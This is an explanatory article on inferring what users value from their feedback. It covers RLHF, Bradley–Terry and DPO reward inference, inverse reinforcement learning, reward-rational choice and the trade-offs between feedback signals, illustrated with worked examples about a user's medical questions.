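# Inferring What Users Value from Their Feedback

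## What it means to infer values from feedback

Value inference means using people's feedback on an AI system to work out what they value. The feedback can be a choice between two answers, a rating, an edit, a click or a reply. Companies and researchers collect this feedback in bulk to train and rank language models, and a score is enough for both purposes. In value inference, the aim is to find the considerations behind the same feedback and state them so that a person can read them and object. The task has no settled name, and work on it appears as inverse constitutional AI, preference reconstruction, the inversion problem and value profiling.

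Suppose a woman often asks a chat assistant medical questions, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with her blood-pressure tablets, whether a mole that has changed colour matters, or how long a child's fever can last before she should worry. Sometimes the assistant shows her two answers and asks which is better. One is long and confident, while the other is three sentences long and advises her to call a pharmacist or doctor. She picks the short, cautious answer in 18 of 20 such cases.

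A user who chooses short, cautious answers to medical questions may value caution. Or she may want something quick to read on her phone in a waiting room, find medical detail frightening, think a machine shouldn't give medical advice at all, or wrongly believe that long answers contain more invented facts. Caution and brevity are confounded in her record, meaning that they always occur together, so her choices cannot show which one mattered.

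### Signals, preferences and values

Each of her clicks is a feedback signal, which is anything a person does that bears on how much an output is worth to them. The annotator is the person who gives the feedback, or a language model that stands in for one. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models, gives examples of how products collect feedback. ChatGPT has shown users two completions side by side. Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, added a button for ties. An early Anthropic research interface used an eight-point scale with no neutral midpoint, and some demonstrations accept only a thumbs up or thumbs down.

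A preference is a person's ranking of one particular option over another, such as one answer about ibuprofen over a different one. A value is a more general and lasting consideration that explains many preferences and that the person would endorse on reflection. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) define a value as what someone deems important, a belief as what they view as true, and a preference as what they select over something else. If the woman with the medical questions picks short answers because she falsely believes long ones contain more errors, that belief explains much of her choice, and correcting it could change what she picks without changing her values.

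Psychologists treat generality as part of what makes something a value. Schwartz (2022), whose theory of ten basic values is widely used in survey research, lists six features common to all values, one of which is that they transcend specific actions and situations. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of honesty, which can matter at work or in school, in sport, business and politics, and with family, friends or strangers. So if the woman values caution, it should also influence her choices when she asks about a mortgage or rewiring a lamp, and when the more cautious of two answers is the longer one. By contrast, "She prefers short, cautious answers to medical questions" only describes the 20 cases.

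Knowing why someone prefers an option also helps a system predict what they would want in new cases. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a system without this knowledge is unlikely to extend the preference to new options in ways the person would endorse. For example, an assistant that wrongly assumed a user chose an answer for its brevity might cut the warning from its next answer about drug interactions.

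Still, people need not act on a value every time. Schwartz adds that people rank their values, that most actions bear on several at once, and that a value guides action when it is both relevant and important to the person. Someone can prize caution and still want a bold answer about which film to see. Schwartz also holds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions and notice them mainly when two that they cherish conflict. It is therefore worth asking the woman outright, but her answer is only one more piece of evidence.

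### From comparisons to a score

To get from choices to anything behind them, one needs a choice model, an assumption about how a person's values produce the feedback we see. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Lambert describes as the backbone of reward modelling. It gives every answer a score, r, and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

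P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the short answer about ibuprofen scores 2 and the long one scores 1, then d is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.368, and 1 divided by 1.368 is 0.73, so the model predicts that the woman picks the short answer 73% of the time. Scores of 11 and 10 would give the same result. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 88% when the short answer scores 2 points higher, and 95% when it scores 3 points higher.

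The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the difference in scores from the choices. The woman chose the short, cautious answer in 90% of cases. If the difference was the same in every pair, the value that best fits her choices is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, or about 2.2. That value fits equally well whether she wanted caution or a quick read. According to Lambert, a single score of this kind has to combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste with the influence of the annotator's psychology and culture and of the interface in which the question appeared.

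Developers fit scores to recorded choices in this way when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF has three steps.

1. Developers collect comparisons. Annotators see a prompt and two answers and mark the better one. This works because people find it much easier to judge an answer than to write a good one.
2. They fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Fitting means adjusting the network until the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the choices that people made are as high as possible. A pair costs the network −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the actual choice: 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 0.31 if it gave 73%.
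3. They train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score highly.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used this recipe, after supervised fine-tuning, to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control, and covers it alongside other techniques of post-training, the stage after a model's general training on text. Developers can reward correctness directly when a task has a checkable result, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests, and they use preferences when no single answer is right.

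None of the three steps requires knowing why the annotators chose as they did. A developer who trained a model on thousands of records like the woman's would make its answers shorter and more guarded without learning which of those two qualities the users wanted.

### The reverse task

Each item of preference data records a choice but not the reason for it, as Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. Inferring values from feedback tries to recover those missing reasons. It uses the same data as RLHF, most often pairs of answers with the better one marked, though ratings, edits and ordinary messages can also be used. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older, related method, estimates the reward function (a rule that scores how good each outcome is) that would explain an agent's observed behaviour.

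Inferred values can take several forms. One is a list of principles, written in ordinary language, that state which of two outputs to prefer, such as "select the more polite output". A list of principles meant to explain or guide judgements is called a constitution. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model gives feedback according to written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) defines the reverse problem, which is to find the constitution of at most n principles with which a language model reproduces the largest possible share of the original choices in a set of comparisons. The paper treats this as compression and describes the result as lossy, because some choices will not fit the principles, and non-unique, because another list might have fitted as well.

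Other methods return weights, one number for each feature of an answer, showing how strongly that feature affects the choice. For the medical questions, the weights might add 1.5 points for advising a call to a doctor and subtract 0.2 for every extra hundred words. A third kind of output is a profile, a short description of one person. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) obtains one by giving a language model a user's past messages and asking for up to five key points on how that user prefers the assistant to respond. Such a profile mostly describes preferences about replies. It might include "Keep health answers brief" without the reason the user wants them brief.

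People want these outputs for different purposes. An auditor, for example, wants to know what a dataset rewards before anyone trains on it. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier findings that annotators sometimes favour assertive or grammatical answers over truthful ones. A model trained on such choices may take on the same bias, and a leaderboard built from them will rank the wrong models highly. A reward model fitted to the same data does not help the auditor much, because it only gives each text a score, without an explanation.

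Another purpose of inferring values is personalisation. An editable constitution for one user would let an assistant adapt to her and let her delete any line that is wrong. Being able to make corrections matters even when nobody intends to retrain a model, because assistants already build profiles of their users. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable* (2026) presents a tool that lets users inspect such a profile. The user uploads an exported chat history, and a language model extracts factual observations from it, then writes inferences that go beyond them, each with a confidence level and a sensitivity score. The tool adapts an earlier system that supplied similar statements to AI assistants as background context, but shows them to the user instead.

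Yun and colleagues had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, then showed them, in two-hour interviews, the values that an AI had inferred from the conversations. Participants objected when the AI made too much of passing remarks, missed cultural nuance or relied on stereotypes. Thirteen of the 20 still left convinced that AI can understand human values. Their conviction shows how persuasive such an account can be, but it is weak evidence that the account was accurate.

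### Whether preferences can stand in for values

Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with people's values, treats preferences as an adequate representation of those values, not just a clue to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this one part of a "preferentist" approach and argue against it at length.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the point that a preference contains little information. Formally, it is an ordering of two options, which may reflect a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgement that one option is better overall. Concepts such as health, humour or helpfulness are "thick" because they describe a thing as well as evaluate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also hold that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, and they propose a three-stage model. A person evaluates the options under several concepts,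 weighs the results against one another ("commensurates" them), and then decides. The woman might judge two answers for safety, clarity and effort, decide that safety matters most tonight, and click, but the dataset would record only the click.

Sometimes a person cannot weigh the competing values against each other. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security without political freedom. That person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. A single score per option cannot represent that state, because any two numbers are either equal or ranked.

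*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that observed choices mix values with impulse, social pressure, addiction and passing fads. A person who puts career before relationships produces the same record whether ambition or outside pressure drives them. Economists have proposed repairs, such as excluding choices people make while addicted or correcting preferences for known biases, but the paper argues that each repair relies on a judgement from outside the preference data about which choices count. It also criticises written principles as text with no commitment to what a value is or how values fit together. Inferring values as sentences instead of scores is not enough to answer that objection.

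In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers to see how often preferences are substituted for values. They began with four highly cited papers on training models from human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept those in which values were a central concern. Two members of the team scored each paper. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 9% treated principles as the basis of values.

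The 82% needs some care, because a sample that grows out of the founding papers of RLHF will naturally contain a lot of preference data, and the scoring form offered only "preferences", "principles" or "not applicable". A paper that used comparisons as evidence of some further standard could easily have been scored as "preferences". The 79% is less reliable, since two readers agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.22. But even if that figure is off by a good deal, the literature seldom explains its central term. Smart and colleagues also quote a franker passage from the InstructGPT paper, which says the model was aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

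The best reply comes from an older argument in welfare economics, which has long measured how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, grant that welfare cannot simply be getting what one prefers, because false beliefs lead people to prefer things that are worse for them. Hausman (2011), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, argues that economists can still treat satisfied preferences as evidence of well-being, under any theory of what well-being consists in. In the same way, the woman's choices can be evidence of her values even if they are not the values themselves.

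Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a good part of this. They observe that annotators in RLHF usually answer a narrower question than what they want for themselves, such as which response is more helpful or less harmful. Preferences in this role, they write, "merely serve as data" from which a machine can learn an approximation of that standard. They also allow learned reward functions in narrow settings where people readily trade off their values, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. But they reject treating preferences as the thing to serve in every part of a person's life.

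*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of social choices, supports the evidential view. It concludes that the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself with calibrated uncertainty. These values are parameters in a model of social motivation, and they cover less than what a person might care about in a medical answer.

Preferences can be poor evidence of values, though. Someone has to show that a given set of choices reflects values closely enough, and the contamination that Edelman and colleagues describe is a reason to doubt this in any particular case. They add that the possible comparisons are endless, so an investigator must pick a few, and picking well requires some prior idea of the value in question. To learn whether a person values integrity, an investigator has to know to ask how they weigh telling the truth against being kind, or whether they keep promises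 under pressure. For the medical questions, the investigator has to think of comparing a long, cautious answer with a short, bold one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could in principle run their three stages in reverse, inferring the weighing from the decision and the values from the weighing. They suspect that decisions alone carry too little information for this, so they propose adding what language models have learned from human writing about how people use words like "helpful" and "honest". The system would then use both the woman's 20 choices and a working knowledge of what people commonly mean by caution in medicine.

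## How the task relates to RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning

RLHF, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and value inference all use what people did to infer something that would explain it. They differ in the evidence they use, the assumptions they require, and what they produce.

| | RLHF | IRL | Value inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Comparisons between answers to the same prompt | A record of what someone did in each situation | Comparisons, ratings, edits, clicks or messages |
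| Assumption | A hidden score lies behind each choice | The person acts nearly optimally for some reward | Lasting considerations, which the person would endorse, lie behind the choices |
| Output | A reward model, then a trained language model | A reward function, often as weights on chosen features | Principles, weights or a profile that a person can read |
| Use | Training a model | Predicting, imitating or improving on behaviour | Auditing a dataset, personalising an assistant, letting users correct it |

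Value inference overlaps with RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). RLHF includes an intermediate inference step, some IRL methods accept comparisons as input, and most of the mathematics used in value inference comes from the other two.

### The inference inside RLHF

Fitting a reward model already involves an inference about people. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual assumption that annotators' choices come from a hidden reward. Someone inferring values could start from the same assumption, but the result would differ. Developers often build a reward model by adding one layer to a language model, which turns its last internal state into a single number with no explanation.

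Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model but keeps the inference. In ordinary RLHF, the language model learns to earn a high reward while paying a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a reference model, which is usually its own earlier version. This problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best possible model π is

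π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1. The best model therefore takes the reference model's probabilities and raises them for answers with a high reward. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and Z(x) cancels because both answers are to the same prompt. This leaves a formula for the annotators' choices that contains only the two language models. DPO adjusts π directly until that formula fits the recorded choices.

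Suppose β is 0.5 and, after training, the model is four times as likely as the reference model to write the short ibuprofen answer and half as likely to write the long one. The implicit rewards are 0.5 × log 4 = 0.69 and 0.5 × log 0.5 = −0.35. The difference is 1.04, which corresponds to annotators choosing the short answer 74% of the time. Anyone with both models can do this calculation for any pair of answers, so a model trained with DPO still contains an estimate of what its annotators preferred.

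That estimate is no easier to interpret than an ordinary reward model. It is also determined only up to a constant that depends on the prompt, so it can rank two answers about ibuprofen but cannot show whether the woman was better served by the answer about ibuprofen than by the one about her mole. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent every pattern of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as existing methods at controlling sentiment, summarising text and producing dialogue. Developers therefore lose little by leaving the reward implicit, and they have little reason of their own to make it easy to interpret.

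### Inverse reinforcement learning

IRL starts from behaviour that unfolds over time. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, state it as a problem of finding out what a decision-maker prefers and by how much. The problem has six parts:

- states, s, which are the situations a person can be in;
- actions, a, which are the things the person can do there;
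- transition probabilities, the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state;
- a policy, π(a|s), the chance that the person takes action a in state s;
- a reward function, r(s,a), which the observer cannot see;
- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer sees a person's states and actions and looks for a reward function under which the behaviour is nearly optimal, meaning that acting differently would have brought the person little more total reward. The total matters because people often accept less reward now for more later. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

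Suppose the woman gets a long answer about ibuprofen and can either read it or ask for a shorter one. Reading it is worth 1 to her. Asking is worth −0.5 because she has to type and wait, but it brings a short answer worth 2 on the next turn. If γ is 0.9, asking has a Q-value of −0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.3, which is more than the value of reading. If she asks, an observer who ignored the next turn would have to conclude that she prefers typing and waiting to reading the long answer.

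People don't always take the best action, so most work uses a noisily rational form, also known as Boltzmann or softmax rationality:

π(a|s) = e^(η·Q(s,a)) / Σ_b e^(η·Q(s,b))

The sum runs over all the actions b open to the person. An action's weight in the choice rises exponentially with its value, and η sets how reliably the person picks the action with the highest value. If η is 0, the woman chooses at random. If η is 1, she asks for a shorter version 57% of the time, and if η is 5, 82% of the time.

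The observer then applies Bayes' rule, starting with a prior probability for each plausible reward function and multiplying it by the probability of the observed actions under that function. Suppose a short answer is worth either 2 to the woman, as above, or 1. If it is worth 1, asking has a Q-value of 0.4, and with η at 5 she would ask only 5% of the time. An observer who began by considering the two values equally likely and saw her ask once would be about 95% sure that a short answer is worth 2. With η at 1, the observer would be only 62% sure. How much one action reveals therefore depends on how rational the observer assumes the person is, which can't be determined from that action alone.

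A choice between two finished answers is the simplest case of this scheme. The choice has no later consequences, so the Q-value is just the reward. With two options and η set to 1, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis make the same distinction between choices among static options, which research on customer preferences studies, and actions in a changing environment. They add that an IRL observer usually cannot influence the situations the person encounters, whereas a developer collecting comparisons decides which pairs to show.

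IRL also aims to improve on the behaviour it observes, which is a reason to infer the reward and not only copy the behaviour. In their experiments, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis accurately inferred preferences from agents that served those preferences imperfectly, then found policies that served the preferences better than the agents' own policies did. Similarly, an assistant that learned why the woman keeps asking for shorter versions could write a short answer the first time.

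However, comparisons can reveal preferences that demonstrated behaviour does not. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who always picks option a over b and c. Any reward function that ranks a highest fits this behaviour, even if it ranks b and c in the wrong order. Asking the person to compare b with c reveals the right order. Methods that learn from such comparisons of behaviour are called preference-based reinforcement learning, and RLHF for language models is one of them.

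*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) proposes a way to train a policy from comparisons without fitting a separate reward function, mainly for simulated control and robotics. For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, because the reward equals the Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state. The method therefore trains the Q-function until the rewards it implies fit the comparisons. "Inverse" refers to computing rewards from Q-values, the reverse of the usual direction. In problems with a single decision and no later states, the method gives the same implicit reward as DPO. Despite its name, it does not infer what people value. Its purpose is to remove the reward function from the process, whereas value inference aims to make that function explicit.

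### Treating all feedback as choice

A comparison, a demonstration and an edit look like different sorts of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers them all if the observer asks what else the person could have done. Their account has two ingredients. One is the choice set, C, the options from which the person chose, whether or not anyone listed them. The other is a grounding function, ψ, which turns each option into the behaviour it stands for, because a reward function can score a robot's path but not a shove or a sentence. The probability of choosing option c is then

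P(c | r, C) = e^(η·r(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ e^(η·r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. A demonstration is a choice from all the paths the person could have taken. Switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it where it stands and letting it carry on. Praise and punishment need more care, since people give them relative to what they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore read a punishment as choosing the behaviour that the person expected over the one that occurred, and a thumbs down on a chatbot's answer might call for the same reading.

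Jeon and colleagues illustrate the account with a robot crossing a floor that has a rug on it. In a simplified version, a person compares two paths to the same goal, one around the rug and one that takes three steps across it. The choice set is the two paths, and the grounding function maps each path to itself. With η equal to 1, she picks the path around the rug 95% of the time if each step on the rug is worth −1 to her, and 5% of the time if each step is worth +1. An observer who initially thought the two values equally likely and saw her pick that path would be 95% sure that she wants the robot off the rug. The observer would learn nothing about how much she values the robot reaching the goal, because both paths reach it and its value cancels.

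In a correction, the person pushes the robot aside as it heads across the rug. She chose that push from all the pushes she could have given, including not pushing at all. The grounding function bends the rest of the robot's path smoothly through the new position and keeps both ends in place. As with the comparison, the robot learns nothing about the goal from the push, since every bent path still ends there. But it does learn that she preferred this push to many others, including gentler ones that would have left it brushing the edge of the rug.

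An edit to a chatbot's answer fits the same pattern. Suppose a draft about ibuprofen covers dosage at length but doesn't mention a pharmacist. The woman adds "Ask your pharmacist first" and leaves the rest alone. She could also have left the draft as it was, cut the detail, or done both. If she cares about caution, adding the advice is worth 2 to her and cutting the detail is worth nothing; if she cares about brevity, these values are reversed. With η at 1, she makes this edit 44% of the time in the first case and 6% in the second, so an observer who started undecided would become 88% sure that she cares about caution. Her 20 comparisons could not distinguish the two cases because the cautious answer was always the short one, but a single edit can because she was able to add advice without cutting detail.

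These inferences depend on getting the choice set right, and nobody can check an implicit set directly. If the app lets the woman add a note but not delete anything, her real options were to add the advice or do nothing. A person who cares only about brevity would have no preference between them and would add the advice half the time, so the same edit should leave the observer only 64% sure that she values caution. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* describes the general problem as a mismatch between the choices a person could have considered and the set that the robot attributes to them. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

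The observer can also use the formula to combine signals, multiplying their probabilities if each signal depends only on the reward. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative signal at the start, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons became more informative later. The type of feedback a person gives can also be evidence, since someone who switches a robot off has decided that a nudge would not be enough.

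People sometimes choose for reasons other than the reward, and Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, examines three such settings. In the first, people try to teach, picking the most instructive action over the best one. Milli proves that it is safer for an observer to assume that they are simply pursuing the reward than to assume that they are teaching. Temptation, the second setting, makes inference harder. A person may eat crisps whenever they are in the cupboard and still prefer a cupboard without them, and an observer who ignores temptation cannot learn that preference from any record of what she eats. Asking her to compare whole cupboards can reveal it. The third setting is social media, where people click, like and share for so many reasons that Milli does not model each action as a rational choice. The thesis treats these signals as evidence of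 what users value rather than as the objective itself, and it uses a rare, explicit signal such as "don't show me this" to learn how to interpret the others.

Reward-rational choice can use more kinds of evidence, but the result is still a reward function over features that someone selected in advance. The rug example has weights for the rug, dirt and the goal because Jeon and colleagues chose those features. If the woman's real concern is that a machine shouldn't give medical advice at all, and no feature represents that, the inference will attribute her choices to a preference for caution or brevity.

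### Separating what a value means from how much it counts

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues come closer to value inference by starting from named values, such as sustainability. They separate what a value means in a given setting, which they assume a whole society agrees on, from how much weight each person gives it.

Their example of two car routes shows why the split matters. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who counts efficiency twice as much as sustainability gives the city route 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She therefore takes the motorway, the less efficient and more sustainable route, even though efficiency matters more to her. Her choice depends on both her weights and the size of the differences between the routes' scores, so an observer who doesn't know the scores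 cannot infer her priorities from it.

The method uses preference-based reinforcement learning to learn what each value means. For each value, it fits a reward function to pairs of action sequences, each labelled with a number for how much better one sequence serves that value than the other. It then holds those reward functions fixed and uses IRL to find the weight one agent gives each value, adjusting the weights until the behaviour they imply matches how often the agent visits each state and takes each action.

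Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried this in two simulations. The first simulated a burning building with 1,200 possible states, in which firefighters weigh professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions). The method learned each value from 10,000 comparisons. It then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002, and the inferred preferences matched their true ones on at least 99% of 1,000 random pairs of action sequences.

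The second simulation had drivers crossing part of the Shanghai road network, with weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method learned the meanings of these values almost perfectly but still got some of the weights wrong. One driver's true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the method returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The learned weights lead to the same routes, apart from ties, and they predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between random pairs. This happened because roads with low fuel use also tend to be fast, so weight could move from efficiency to sustainability without changing the route. Anyone reading the learned weights would have wrongly concluded that this driver cared about the environment.

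Conditions were favourable in both simulations. The agents chose by their values alone except in ties, all shared the same understanding of each value, and the IRL step used their exact policies rather than a limited record of trips. The success in the firefighter simulation therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it is little evidence that the method would work on real people. The failure in the road simulation is more useful for value inference because it happened under the same conditions and was not apparent from the predictive accuracy, which was high.

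### When the person is still learning

IRL normally requires that people already know how to get what they want. Someone new to a film service may not yet know that she likes thrillers, so what she watches in her first month will reflect both her taste and her exploration. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person from her actions, without seeing the rewards she gets.

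The answer depends on how she learns. The weaker assumption is that she is a "no-regret" learner, which means that her average loss from not always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find her best action easily by guessing at each step that it is the last action she took. When the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from this rule is at most 1 more than her own. If there are several states, the extra loss is at most the number of states.

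Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can give a general guarantee for inferring anything beyond the best action. A viewer who watches a thriller every night from the start may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like all genres equally. Either way, she has nothing to regret. The observer must be badly wrong about one of these two possible viewers, and the total error grows in proportion to time. The same holds for predicting how a noisily rational person with her reward function would spread her choices.

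The stronger assumption is that she is noisily rational about her current estimates, and that those estimates approach the truth. She then still chooses worse options sometimes, but less often the worse they are. Suppose she ends up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With η at 1, the gap in reward between two genres is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares, so thrillers are worth 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of an observer using this rule shrinks towards zero if she learns fast enough and samples every option often enough. The guarantee weakens if she rarely picks some option. It remains a conjecture that an observer can also match her full pattern of choices at a similar rate.

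An observer can therefore learn less about a person's values from a perfectly steady habit than from an unsteady one, because the lapses show how she ranks the other options. This is true only if the lapses depend on her values. If she watched three documentaries because her flatmate had the remote, the formula would still count them as evidence of a mild liking for documentaries. The observer also has to know or assume η.

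### Inferring the goals of a trained model

A language model also acts, by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another, so researchers can apply IRL to it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the reward behind models trained with RLHF to avoid toxic language. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, against a reward model they had built themselves, so they knew what reward they should recover.

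Joselowitz and colleagues took non-toxic outputs from the model after RLHF as the behaviour to explain and toxic outputs from the model before RLHF as the contrast. They then fitted a linear reward on the original model's internal representation of each text, with a larger penalty whenever a toxic text scored higher than a non-toxic one. The recovered reward classified texts as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. They also trained fresh models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% with the original reward and 6.2% with the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. When the first round of RLHF had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model classified texts no better than chance, and training on it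 raised toxicity to 16.5%.

These results show that a recovered reward can serve the same purpose as the original, but they are weaker evidence that the two are the same. The training pairs were already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so the method could have learned to detect toxicity without learning much about the model's own goal. Both recovered rewards were also slightly more accurate than the original reward model, whereas a faithful copy would have made the same mistakes as the original.

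The recovered reward was not unique either. Sixty rounds of fitting gave 60 reward functions, and of eight that classified about equally well, some mainly punished toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength and suggest that each version corresponds to different human preferences. That is hard to accept, because the model was trained with a single known reward. The variety shows that different reward functions can fit the same outputs, so it isn't evidence that people's preferences differ.

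Even a perfect reconstruction of the reward would have described what shaped the model, not what its users value. In ordinary RLHF, annotators' choices shape a reward model, which then shapes the language model, and either step can introduce errors. An auditor can use the language model's outputs to study what it learned to pursue, but should go back to the annotators' choices to find out what they cared about.

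More recent work at least makes the recovered reward readable. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, infer a reward from example answers using eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. A simple classifier learns to tell the example answers from a model's own, and its weights show which features, alone or in pairs, distinguish the two. Wiliński and colleagues fitted one classifier for adult readers and one for children, then used them to train a model that had already learned to imitate the examples. An AI judge preferred its answers to those of the original model in 86% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, against 79% with imitation alone. But GPT-5.1 wrote the example answers for both audiences, so the weights for the younger audience describe how GPT-5.1 writes for children. Children or their parents might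 weigh the features differently.

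## Choosing feedback signals and a model of how people produce them

To infer what users value, researchers must decide which feedback to collect and what to assume about how people produce it. These decisions depend on each other. Clicks are easy to record, but interpreting them requires a detailed model of why people click. A user who spends a minute writing a reason provides part of that model directly.

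### What each signal costs and reveals

| Signal | Cost to the user | What it can reveal | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Reading two answers | Which of the two she ranks higher | The order on the screen, the wording of the question |
| Rating | A tap, or more thought on a long scale | Whether an answer was good enough | Her mood and the standard she has in mind |
| Written reason | Typing | A consideration she noticed | What is easy to put into words or sounds respectable |
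| Edit | Reworking the text | Which part she would change, and how | What the app lets her change, how much effort she will spend |
| Conversational reply | Nothing extra | What the answer failed to give her | Politeness, a change of subject |
| Engagement | Nothing extra | What holds her attention | Habit, temptation, position on the page |

A rating can show that an answer fell short of the user's standard, while a comparison of two answers shows only which is better. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary one, which works like the rater's standard. Suppose the woman with the medical questions has a standard that scores 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she gives a thumbs up to an answer that scores 2 in 73% of cases, and to one that scores 0 in 27%. The drawback of ratings is that her standard can change. If she gets used to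 better answers, she may stop giving a thumbs up to an answer that once earned one, even though her values haven't changed.

An investigator can chain comparisons. If people prefer A to B and B to C, the investigator can infer without asking that they prefer A to C. However, *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that a comparison can strongly indicate which of two items is better but give little information about which items are among the best.

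Sources disagree about which signal is easier to collect. Both of these papers treat ratings as easier. But *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) cites experiments by Khan and colleagues in which people took 60% less time to compare items than to rate them, and *Comparative Separation* (2026) cites similar work that found comparing less tiring. That research concerned software planning, where a rating is an estimate of how much work a task will take, which is hard to produce from nothing. Giving a thumbs up to an answer the user has just read is easy, whereas a comparison requires her to read another answer. *The Benefits of Diversity* identifies a simple setting in which a mix of both signals gives more accurate scores than either alone on the same budget.

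A written reason can separate considerations that always occur together in people's choices. If the woman writes "I wanted to know whether to call someone", the investigator learns more about caution than from five more clicks. But what people mention depends on how they give feedback. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compared website critiques from several sources. Critiques that people wrote dealt most often with filters and sorting (25%) and with the cart and checkout (20%), while critiques from people's interaction with the sites dealt most often with search and its results (26%). An investigator with only the written critiques might conclude that people care little about search.

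*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an easier way to get reasons. After each choice, the annotator sees statements of what the system would infer from it and can accept, remove or change each one. The woman, for example, could remove "prefers shorter answers" after her first click. These corrections then shape the starting assumptions of a Bradley–Terry model with a weight for each consideration. However, people may accept plausible statements about themselves too readily, as some participants may have done in Yun and colleagues' month-long chatbot study.

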